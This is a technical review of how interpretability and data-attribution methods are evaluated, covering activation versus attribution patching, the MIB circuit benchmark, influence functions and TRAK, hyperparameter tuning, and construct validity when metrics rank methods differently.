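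*RelP* presents its two changes as a way to approximate exact patching more faithfully. This is plausible for the halving, which corrects the double count in the query–key example from 360 to 180. But treating normalization as constant can make the approximation worse. When exact patching weakens one signal, normalization enlarges the others, and holding it constant leaves out this part of the exact effect. GIM makes the same two changes, but its stated aim is to estimate joint effects. Both methods find better circuits than EAP-IG, so we can't tell from their success whether being closer to exact patching helps.

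Exact patching remains, by definition, the standard for measuring what a single component does. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses it as the causal reference and describes Guided-AP, a method that learns attribution patching's systematic errors from a small number of exact measurements and corrects the remaining estimates. In the backup network, such a correction would lower part a's score from 1 to 0.1, which would make the score correct but the one-part circuit worse.

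Attribution patching can also fail. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models miscount closing parentheses in code. In preliminary tests, EAP found no circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so they switched to exact patching and required a faithfulness of 0.9. To limit the computation, they patched whole attention heads, of which their models had between 144 and 1,200, and kept all the feed-forward (MLP) layers in the circuit. Both choices make the task easier than selecting individual edges, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exact measurement.

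The exact scores were less useful when Rai and colleagues tried to improve the models by amplifying heads. Amplifying the heads with the largest patching effects helped models with more than a billion parameters but not most of the smaller ones. It worked better to choose heads by how reliably their own output favoured the correct token. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads chosen this way raised accuracy to about 100% on inputs that needed four closing parentheses. Amplifying five more heads from the patched circuit, all of which acted earlier in the prompt, lowered it to 4%.

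## Which reversals survive repetition?

The reversal between exact patching and EAP on Qwen held up when Mueller and colleagues switched to new test sentences. Other rankings are less stable. Two methods can swap ranks under a single metric because a researcher tuned one of them better, averaged it over more models or drew a different sample. When two metrics rank the methods differently, that is evidence about the metrics only if these causes cannot explain the difference.

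### Tuning

Influence functions and TRAK both have settings that their formulas don't determine. The most important is the damping λ, also called regularization. A damped influence function multiplies the gradient in a direction with curvature σ by 1/(σ + λ), so flat directions dominate the scores if λ is too small. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers this factor from 909 to 91 in a flat direction with σ = 0.001, but leaves it close to 1 in a steep direction with σ = 1.

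Wang, Deng and colleagues measured how much hyperparameter choices affect LDS in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025). They tested influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and LoGRA on a digit classifier, an image classifier and GPT-2, with 50 retrained models in each experiment. For influence functions that use conjugate gradients (CG) to handle the inverse Hessian, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

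Settings can also interact. TRAK did badly with a projection to 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but with tuned damping, this projection gave a better LDS than smaller ones. TRAK probably did badly at first because a matrix built from many dimensions and few examples is nearly impossible to invert. With 5,000 training examples and 8,192 dimensions, it has no inverse without damping. Changing only the damping can therefore reverse the ranking of two versions of TRAK under the same metric.

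Wang and colleagues varied settings within each method, so their results show how much settings can change a score, but not which method wins after equal tuning. The possible change is still large compared with many published gaps between methods. In the *Bergson* comparison, SOURCE's LDS was 1.5 times that of EK-FAC, and in *LoRIF* the leading method's LDS was 1.1 times that of its competitor. A threefold change in score could reverse either ranking, although the size of that change partly reflects how bad the worse setting was.

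The best settings also differ between tasks. Scores from the model saved after five passes through the data were best for the digit classifier but poor for the image classifier. Tuning once and copying the values to a new task therefore does not treat the methods equally.

Benchmarks, including *dattri*, have mostly used the settings from each method's original paper. Wang and colleagues say this is because retraining takes so much computation. That is a serious obstacle for someone with a single large model, but less so for a benchmark, which can reuse the same retrained models to score every setting. Wang and colleagues also offer a way to choose λ without retraining, but they derived it by analysing what maximizes LDS, so it may still favour that metric over LOO correlation or mislabel detection.

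### Different Hessians under one name

The quality of the Hessian approximation matters as well. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, separated the steps that lead from the full Hessian to K-FAC, a common approximation:

1. The generalized Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but drops the curvature of the network itself.
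2. A block-diagonal version ignores interactions between layers.
3. K-FAC treats the inputs to a layer as independent of the gradients that come back to it.

EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but corrects the amount of curvature along each one. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and its input a and gradient g are both 2 for half of the examples and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature term is the average of a²g², which is 8. EK-FAC gets this right, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g² and gets 4. If instead a is 2 and g is 0 for half of the examples, and a is 0 and g is 2 for the rest, EK-FAC correctly gives 0 while K-FAC still gives 4.

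Hong and colleagues tested the Hessian approximations on small networks of varying depth, width and training time, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. Better approximations consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's errors in the amount of curvature caused most of the loss in score quality. The result could have been different, because the influence-function formula is itself only an approximation for such networks, and its errors might have cancelled those in the Hessian. We don't yet know whether K-FAC's curvature errors also matter most in large language models.

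Papers that report results for "influence functions" may thus be testing methods of very different quality. In *dattri*, which computed influence functions with CG and three other approximations, TRAK had the highest LDS on the digit network. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, influence functions computed with EK-FAC beat TRAK on LDS for FashionMNIST, with one model and with ten. The ranking reverses between these studies even though the metric is the same. The datasets also differ, so the Hessian approximation may not be the only cause.

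### Averaging over models

Those studies also differ in the number of trained models. *Dattri* used up to 50 models for TRAK and only one for influence functions. Bae and colleagues used ten for every method. Using ten models instead of one narrowed SOURCE's lead on FashionMNIST from 0.16 to 0.08 over influence functions and from 0.38 to 0.27 over TRAK. The order did not change, but unequal averaging would have hidden most of SOURCE's lead over influence functions, which scored 0.45 with ten models, compared with 0.46 for SOURCE with one.

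A rough calculation suggests that ten models may be too few to settle TRAK's rank. If each model adds independent noise to the scores, averaging ten of them can multiply a correlation by at most √10 (about 3.2). TRAK's LDS rose from 0.08 to 0.26, which matches that limit within rounding, so its scores from a single model must have been mostly noise. On the same assumption, influence functions would level off just below 0.5 and SOURCE at about 0.54. TRAK could still be rising steeply at ten models and might overtake either of them by 50 models.

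The calculation is only approximate for TRAK because its ten models were trained on random halves of the data, unlike the other methods' models. Giving every method the same number of models therefore makes their computation more comparable than their training conditions.

### Stopping training early

Influence functions no longer scored higher than TracIn on LDS when Bae and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data. They tested this on two tasks: the Concrete regression dataset with corrupted target values, and FashionMNIST with 30% of the examples relabelled.

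A possible explanation comes from SOURCE, which replaces the 1/σ in influence functions with (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, where σ is the curvature in a given direction, η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps. After short training, this factor is close to ηK in every direction. TracIn ignores curvature and in effect also treats all directions alike, so it is nearly right for short runs. After long training, the factor is close to 1/σ, so influence functions are nearly right. The change comes at roughly ηKσ = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, directions with a curvature well below 0.1 still behave as in a short run.

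Bae and colleagues show that a single-segment version of SOURCE is approximately an influence function with damping λ = 1/(ηK), which would be 0.1 in this example. Some of the disadvantage of influence functions after short training may therefore come from poorly tuned damping. Corrupting the data could also have contributed to the change in ranking on these two tasks. However, SOURCE also beat influence functions on linear models that had not finished training, which supports training length as an explanation.

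### New questions for the same circuits

For component attribution, MIB's public and private test sets show how often methods swap order when only the test questions change. Excluding random circuits, the CPR tables from Mueller and colleagues contain 303 pairs of methods across 11 combinations of model and task. In ten of these combinations, only 10 of 282 pairs swap order between the two sets. Five of those 10 pairs are in the multiple-choice task, where each set has just 50 questions.

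CPR was especially stable for Gemma on the easy science questions, with 1,188 questions in each set. No method's CPR changed by more than 0.01 between the sets, and no pair of methods changed order. Switching from CPR to CMD reverses 4 of the 21 pairs, and the same four reverse in both sets. For example, NAP-IG beats EAP on CPR by 1.53 to 1.08 but has a much worse CMD, 0.28 compared with 0.04. On the private set, the scores are 1.54 and 1.08 for CPR, and 0.27 and 0.04 for CMD. New questions therefore cannot explain this conflict. However, it is not a strict reversal, because MIB builds different circuits for the two metrics.

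The exception is Llama-3.1 on the hard science questions, where information flow routes (IFR) has the lowest CPR of seven methods on the public set and the highest on the private set.

| Method | CPR, public | CPR, private | CMD, public | CMD, private |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| EAP | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG, blended layer by layer | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
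| NAP-IG | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IFR | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

IFR did improve, but it came first mainly because the gradient methods collapsed. IFR's figures are plausible because its CPR and CMD add to 1.00 on both sets, as they should when the circuits are the same and none outperforms the model. On the private set, the other methods' CPR was close to that of random circuits (0.25), but their CMD hardly changed.

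Chance differences between questions are a poor explanation for a fall from 0.98 to 0.31. Each set has 586 questions. On the easy questions with the same model, CPR changed by at most 0.01 for EAP and for EAP-IG with blended prompts. The CPR of the layer-by-layer version of EAP-IG fell from 0.71 to 0.27 on those questions, but its CMD again stayed the same, at 0.30. Because CPR uses signed scores and CMD uses absolute ones, a fault in how the researchers built or evaluated the signed circuits would produce this pattern. Unusual questions in the private set are a less likely explanation, because they would probably have worsened the results of the absolute-score circuits too.

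The 2025 shared task does not settle whether the reversals survive repetition. Arad and colleagues label their results as private-set scores, including a CPR of 0.98 for EAP-IG on the hard questions. However, the CPR figures for all eight MIB methods in their table match MIB's public scores to two decimals in every combination, so the paper probably reprints the public scores under the wrong label. Comparisons in that table between the new entries and the older methods may therefore mix two test sets, and IFR's move from last to first should not count as a finding about the methods until someone repeats the evaluation.

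### New data for finding circuits

The public and private sets both test circuits found from the same training examples, so even a perfect match between the sets would not show whether a different sample would have led to different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, using the IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement tasks. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement (a bootstrap) and searched for a circuit each time.

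The average Jaccard index between circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average of at least 0.8 as the standard for a stable circuit, which corresponds to sharing about 89%.

Circuits from different resamples also differed in how well they matched the full model. On average, they gave a different answer from the model on 44% of inputs, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between resamples. If two methods each used their own random sample, a 10-point difference between their error rates could easily be due to chance.

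Méloux and colleagues also measured how much the scores of individual edges vary between prompts in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, while for EAP it often exceeded the mean. They conclude that stable circuits are hard to identify from a limited sample. The difficulty depends on the sample size, because averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean for exact effects and 10% for EAP. Even the larger error matters only for edges whose scores are close to the cut-off.

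By these figures, exact patching needs about a quarter as many prompts as EAP for the same relative precision. If this also holds on Qwen, using fewer examples is less likely to explain exact patching's poor CMD there.

The ranking of methods can be stable even when the circuits are unstable. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG selected different edges but tied under the same aggregation and patching settings, with errors of 0.20 on Greater-Than and 0.69 on IOI. An error of 0.69 suggests that none of them found a useful IOI circuit. The IOI circuits also had only 3 to 12 edges. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the Jaccard index to 0.71, so low overlap between such small circuits may come from a few borderline edges.

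To find out whether the ranking is stable, researchers would have to run both methods on each resample and count how often one beats the other. Méloux and colleagues studied the stability of circuits rather than rankings, so their results show that this test is needed but not whether rankings are stable.

### Testing a claimed reversal

A practical test of whether methods A and B reverse between two metrics has five steps:

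1. Use the same model, training data, implementations and queries for both metrics. For circuits, compute both metrics on the same circuits.
2. Give both methods the same tuning budget and the same number of trained models, and choose their settings on separate validation queries. Keep those settings for both metrics.
3. Subtract B's score from A's for each query, then average these paired differences under each metric.
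4. Resample the queries with replacement, recompute both averages, and repeat this several thousand times to get a 95% interval for each gap. Resample the retrained models as well, or the training examples used to find the circuits, because they also contribute error.
5. Accept the reversal only if one interval is entirely above zero and the other entirely below it, after flipping the sign of any metric where lower is better.

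Pairing scores by query can greatly narrow the confidence interval for the difference between two methods. Suppose the scores of methods A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 100 queries, and their correlation is 0.9 because some queries are hard for both. If A leads by 0.03 on average, a 95% interval that ignores the pairing runs from about −0.03 to 0.09. The paired interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, which excludes zero.

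A researcher who looks for reversals among many methods also needs to correct for the number of comparisons. Ten methods form 45 pairs. If every pair had a clear gap on one metric and no true gap on the other, about one would pass the test by chance.

The reversal between BM25 and TRAK in fact tracing has enough data to pass the statistical part of the test. BM25 led by 0.35 on MRR, but deleting TRAK's passages lowered accuracy on 50 facts by 24 points more than deleting BM25's. The 95% interval for that 24-point gap would run from about 7 to 41 points even if the two deletions had damaged entirely different facts, which is the worst case for a paired comparison. The worst-case interval for the MRR gap also excludes zero, even with only 50 facts. Both intervals treat the facts as independent, although the researchers deleted the passages for all 50 together. Still, the eight retrained models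 and the similar results with LESS make a chance result unlikely. Equal tuning could overturn the reversal only by closing one of these two large gaps.

There is not enough published data to establish that the possible reversal involving SOURCE on CIFAR-10 survives repetition. Bae and colleagues give 95% intervals for each method's LDS, but the top-k removal test has only 100 images, and the published misclassification rates do not show which images each method's deletions affected. Suppose SOURCE's deletions flipped 10 more predictions than a competitor's. If the methods differed on 20 images, 15 in SOURCE's favour and 5 against, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 19 points. If they differed on 40 images, 25 to 15, it would run from about −2 to 22. Outcomes for individual images would show which interval is right, but the comparison would still be unequal because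 TRAK's and SOURCE's ten models were trained differently.

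## What do reversals show about whether a metric is valid?

Repeating an experiment can show that a reversal is real, but not which of the two metrics to trust. For example, BM25's lead on retrieving facts and TRAK's lead on deletion are both too large to be chance. A metric can be reliable, giving the same result every time, and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s with tests of intelligence and personality, and most of their reasoning applies to attribution metrics.

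### Evidence for validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished tests that predict a known outcome from tests of something nobody can observe directly. An employer who uses a block-moving test to hire workers only needs to know whether the score predicts job performance. No single outcome can settle whether a test measures anxiety, so researchers have to predict what else should be true if it does, then check.

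In data attribution, someone who plans to delete documents and retrain a model has a clear outcome to predict, but in component attribution there is no such outcome against which to check how well a circuit explains a model.

Agreement with other measures of the same thing is also evidence that a metric is valid, if the measures work differently. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between very similar methods of measuring a trait, and validity as agreement between very different ones. In one of their examples, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The high correlation came mostly from the shared rating procedure.

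A test can also be invalid because it correlates too strongly with measures of something else. The parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think the social intelligence test measured a separate ability. Mislabel detection raises a similar concern, because sorting examples by training loss can find mislabeled ones without any attribution method.

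*Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses these ideas to assess language-model benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses them statistically with a latent factor model. In the simplest version of the model, each benchmark score is a shared ability multiplied by a weight, plus an error specific to that benchmark. A shared factor can still come from a shared procedure, as it did with the classmates' ratings.

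In fact tracing, BM25 beat gradient methods on retrieval but lost to the best of them on deletion and tail-patch. We would expect this pattern if influence and relevance are different properties. But none of these experiments used both deletion and tail-patch, so they don't directly show that the two influence measures agree.

Some agreement between attribution metrics is not evidence of validity. CPR and CMD, for instance, must agree about the same circuits if no circuit outperforms the model. Agreement between MIB's public and private test sets shows reliability, since only the questions change. The agreement between LDS and tail-patch in *LoRIF* is better evidence of validity because the interventions differ, but it holds mainly among gradient methods.

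### Four readings of a reversal

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a failed prediction can mean that the test does not measure what it should, that the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or that the experiment did not check the prediction properly. Revising the theory may involve splitting one concept into two. A reversal between attribution metrics has similar explanations.

Two metrics can disagree and both be valid, because they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes this argument about explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. Two of the metrics it discusses are sufficiency, which keeps only the selected words, and comprehensiveness, which deletes them.

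Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.5 probability of being positive, plus 0.3 if it contains "superb" or "excellent" and 0.1 if it contains "recommended". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

| Selected word | Score with only that word | Score without that word |
|---|---:|---:|
| superb | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| recommended | 0.6 | 0.8 |

By exact measurement, "Superb" is the better explanation on sufficiency, because keeping it preserves more of the score, while "Recommended" is better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score more.

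Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to show, and that this has to be decided from the explanation's intended use. Their formal definition of disagreement requires only one model, one input and one pair of explanations, so a case that meets it shows that metrics can conflict but not how often they do. They also leave out tests that retrain the model.

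This reading is easy to abuse because anyone can explain away a conflict by saying that the metrics measure different things. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data after a researcher splits a concept. Among the documented reversals, the one in fact tracing comes closest to meeting that requirement and best fits the first reading. If BM25 does well on retrieval because queries and passages share words, it should lose its lead when they share fewer. BM25 did lose its lead in the altered-facts experiment by Jiao and colleagues, where retrieval and deletion ranked five methods in the same order.

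A reversal may mean that one of the metrics is invalid. A good way to check is to see whether a worse answer can score higher than a perfect one. CPR fails this test as a measure of how well a circuit explains a model, because circuits that outperform the model score higher than a perfect copy of it. It is still a reasonable measure of how well a method finds components that help with a task.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into many simpler features. Researchers usually check whether the directions an autoencoder uses to rebuild the signals align with known features. But a different part of the autoencoder determines whether a feature activates on a given input, so good alignment does not show that the feature has any effect, and testing for one requires an intervention.

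In both examples, the problem is what researchers conclude from the score. Cronbach and Meehl made the general point that we validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. MRR is a valid measure of whether a method finds passages that state a fact, but a poor measure of which passages taught the model that fact. The same reversal between BM25 and TRAK can therefore fit the first reading or the second, depending on what researchers conclude from the MRR scores.

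Some metrics compare a method's scores with a reference that may be less accurate than the method itself. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against the ratings of a psychiatrist, who turns out to have rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. They also point out that a better measure can eventually replace its reference. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but now trust thermometers more than touch.

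The human-found IOI circuit is the best candidate for a flawed reference, because scoring against it may penalize ACDC for leaving out backup heads. To confirm this, researchers would need to correct the circuit without looking at any method's scores and then find that the ranking changed. They have not done this, so a flawed circuit is still only a plausible explanation for ACDC's lower scores.

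**The difference is noise.** Two noisy metrics can disagree even if they measure the same thing. If their errors are independent, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a metric's reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. Two metrics with reliabilities of 0.5 would correlate at no more than 0.5 on average, and would often rank close competitors differently. The clearest case is LoGRA's slight lead over LoRIF in the 128-block deletion test.

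More data would settle a case like that, but rerunning an experiment with the same faulty code would reproduce the fault. IFR's move from last place to first on MIB's hard science questions looks more like a fault than noise. Exact patching's poor CMD on Qwen doesn't clearly fit any of the four readings, and a separate implementation of exact patching would be the most useful next test.

### When methods and metrics share machinery

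A method may also score well because its developers built it around the metric. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, introduced AirRep, which learns to predict the results of retraining. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets of training data and measured how much each subset helped with a set of queries. They then trained a text-embedding model to rank the subsets. If subset i helped more than subset j, training minimized

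−w log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ)

where fᵢ and fⱼ are AirRep's scores for the two subsets, σ is the logistic function, and the weight w is larger when the measured difference is larger. This objective rewards putting random subsets in the right order, which is also what LDS measures.

On four held-out test sets, AirRep had an average LDS of 0.262, compared with 0.185 for the best version of LoGRA and 0.077 for GTE-Small, the embedding model that AirRep started from. Because the test sets were held out, memorization alone can't explain AirRep's score. But the test used the same procedure as AirRep's training, so a high LDS is weaker evidence for AirRep than for a method that wasn't trained that way.

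Cronbach and Meehl point out that if coaching improves both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, the test probably measures something real, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. AirRep's training is a form of coaching for LDS, and it also improved results on other tests. Sun and colleagues checked whether the top-scored training example came from the same task as the query. Accuracy on FLAN, a collection of language tasks, rose from 50.6% for GTE-Small to 86.4% for AirRep. AirRep also selected training data much better than GTE-Small and about as well as the gradient methods. These results support LDS as a metric as well as AirRep as a method.

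AirRep's lead over LoGRA carried over less well to the classification tests, where it was only 1 to 4 points. This is probably because of how AirRep combines scores. It gives more weight to the examples in a subset that matter most for the query, instead of just adding up the scores. Without this weighting, its LDS was 0.198, only slightly above LoGRA's. The weighting helps predict the effect of a group but matters much less when a test uses only the top example.

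The rankings may also reverse on SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses labelled safe or unsafe. AirRep beat GTE-Small on LDS by 0.461 to 0.268, but GTE-Small was better at finding examples with the same safety label, by 90.6% to 87.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep did worse because its training data contained no harmful content. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 test examples. A 95% interval for the gap would then run from about −0.5 to 7.3 points, ignoring that both methods were tested on the same examples, so the gap could be due to chance.

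Circuit methods also overlap with their metrics. UGS trains its mask to preserve the model's output, which is close to what CMD measures. But UGS also did fairly well at recovering MIB's known circuit, which it was not trained to do, so its good CMD scores probably don't come only from this overlap.

The choice of ablation may give some methods a larger advantage. MIB evaluates circuits with counterfactual signals. Mueller and colleagues compared EAP scores computed with counterfactual signals to those computed with average signals. The counterfactual version had a better CMD in all 11 combinations of model and task, including 0.03 against 0.29 for IOI on GPT-2. On the model with a known circuit, the average-signal version had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.73, although a gap that small may be noise.

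Mueller and colleagues expected the counterfactual version to do well because its circuits come from a setting closer to the evaluation and because counterfactual signals isolate the relevant information more precisely. Testing both sets of circuits with both ablations would separate these two explanations. If each set did best under its own ablation, the match between method and metric would be the more likely explanation.

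*MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to find circuits, acknowledges that a faithful circuit may be an artefact of the agent's reward. It adds three checks: whether the circuit contains the components that people found, whether ablating it destroys the behaviour, and whether it beats a random circuit of the same size. The random comparison is the weakest check, because a circuit that exploits the faithfulness measure would beat a random one on faithfulness. Ablating the circuit is a better check because it uses a different intervention.

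### Models and data with known answers

Researchers can avoid relying on another metric by building the correct answer into the model or the data. InterpBench is a collection of small models with known circuits, and it inspired the model that Mueller and colleagues trained for MIB. For data attribution, Quirke and colleagues provide a generator of synthetic facts for testing whether a method can retrieve the passages that logically imply an answer.

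Built-in answers don't depend on an annotator's judgement or on the output of another attribution method. They also let researchers test the metrics themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models so that one of two written explanations is known to be faithful, then measures how often each metric scores that one higher. A similar test for circuits would compare the known circuit with versions that have a few wrong edges. A valid faithfulness metric should usually score the known circuit higher. MIB's results for its known-circuit model use AUROC, so they compare attribution methods but do not test CPR or CMD.

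The main objection is that these models may not resemble naturally trained ones. Mueller and colleagues say the tasks in earlier benchmarks of this type are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Their own model's training discourages components outside the known circuit from affecting the output, whereas naturally trained models often have backup components. That training also uses the same kind of intervention as exact patching, so the known circuit is not a fully independent standard for judging patching methods.

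MIB's published scores allow a rough check of how well rankings transfer from a known circuit to natural models. For eight methods that do not use average or optimized ablations, Kendall's tau between AUROC on the known circuit and CMD on IOI is 0.61 for Qwen but only 0.11 for GPT-2. Exact patching causes most of the disagreement on GPT-2, where it has the worst AUROC but the best CMD. Without it, tau is 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen. At least for this task, rankings on a known circuit are somewhat informative about natural models, but one method's result can be very misleading.

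A method that fails on the simple, clean circuit of an artificially trained model may still succeed on a messy natural one, because natural models may not be harder in every way that matters. An artificially trained model can have peculiarities of its own, and exact patching's below-chance score on the known circuit probably reflects one of these or a fault in the test.

A different limitation of synthetic data is that it can test whether a method finds the relevant group of passages, but not whether the size of each passage's score is right. A generator can guarantee that only certain passages contain a fact, so a model that knows the fact must have learned it from them, but this does not show how much each passage contributed. All of these passages are correct answers in a retrieval test, even if they are interchangeable and removing any one of them would have no effect.

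Editing a naturally trained model is a promising compromise. The altered-facts experiment did something similar for data by adding false facts to an ordinary language model's training set, so the researchers knew where the false answers came from and the rest of the model remained realistic.

### Choosing a metric

The most useful thing a paper on attribution can do is state which intervention its scores should predict. "This passage influenced the answer" could mean that deleting the passage would change the answer, that deleting every similar passage would change it, or that training on the passage again would strengthen the answer. The first claim should be tested by leave-one-out retraining with enough repetitions, the second by joint deletion, and the third by tail-patch.

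Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a similar rule for causal claims in mechanistic interpretability. They say authors should list the assumptions behind a claim, test at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption were false. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not switch on a dormant backup component.

In an audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu found that five used a metric such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the necessary assumptions, and three more partly did so. They chose the papers deliberately, so these counts don't estimate how common the practice is in the field. A larger audit of 30 papers used only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence about the full papers.

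Quirke and colleagues chose a test that matched their intended use. They wanted to identify text that gives a language model hazardous knowledge of biology, so that developers could filter it out. They scored individual tokens (words or parts of words) with MAGIC, removed the top 10% and retrained the model. Its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens. This result is more relevant to filtering than an LDS.

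A second metric is most useful if it could show that the first conclusion is wrong. In the biology example, researchers could measure the loss on unrelated text. If that loss rose just as much, the method would have found tokens important for language in general. For a circuit, researchers could test faithfulness with a different type of ablation, or ablate the circuit itself.

Knowing what an attribution will be used for does not always settle which metric is right. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure from researchers at a US bank for telling rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision, as the law requires. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. In such cases, researchers should report whether the ranking of methods depends on which of the remaining options is chosen.

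### Is one shared score better?

Researchers who choose their own metrics can make a new method look better than it is. Suppose the new method is no better than its rival, and each method is equally likely to score higher on any given metric. With five independent metrics, the new method will lead on at least one 97% of the time. Its developers could then find a use that seems to justify that metric. A shared benchmark prevents this by fixing the metric, data and implementation in advance.

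Mueller and colleagues created MIB partly because papers had been comparing new methods with old ones using improvised tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that incompatible metrics make it hard for interpretability research to build on earlier results. A common score also has practical value because most users cannot retrain a model hundreds of times to test every method for their own purpose.

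These are strong arguments for shared tests, but they do not require combining metrics into one score. Doing so means choosing weights. If method A leads by 0.1 on one metric and method B leads by 0.1 on the other, the method that leads on the more heavily weighted metric wins. MIB keeps CPR and CMD separate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes testing methods on five dimensions: faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability.

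Benchmark designers could choose a small set of metrics in advance and state what each is for. This would prevent most of the cherry-picking without hiding reversals. The benchmark should also include at least one test that developers do not optimize for. MIB's private questions make it harder to tune a method to particular test items, but they don't show whether a method does well only because its training objective resembles the metric.
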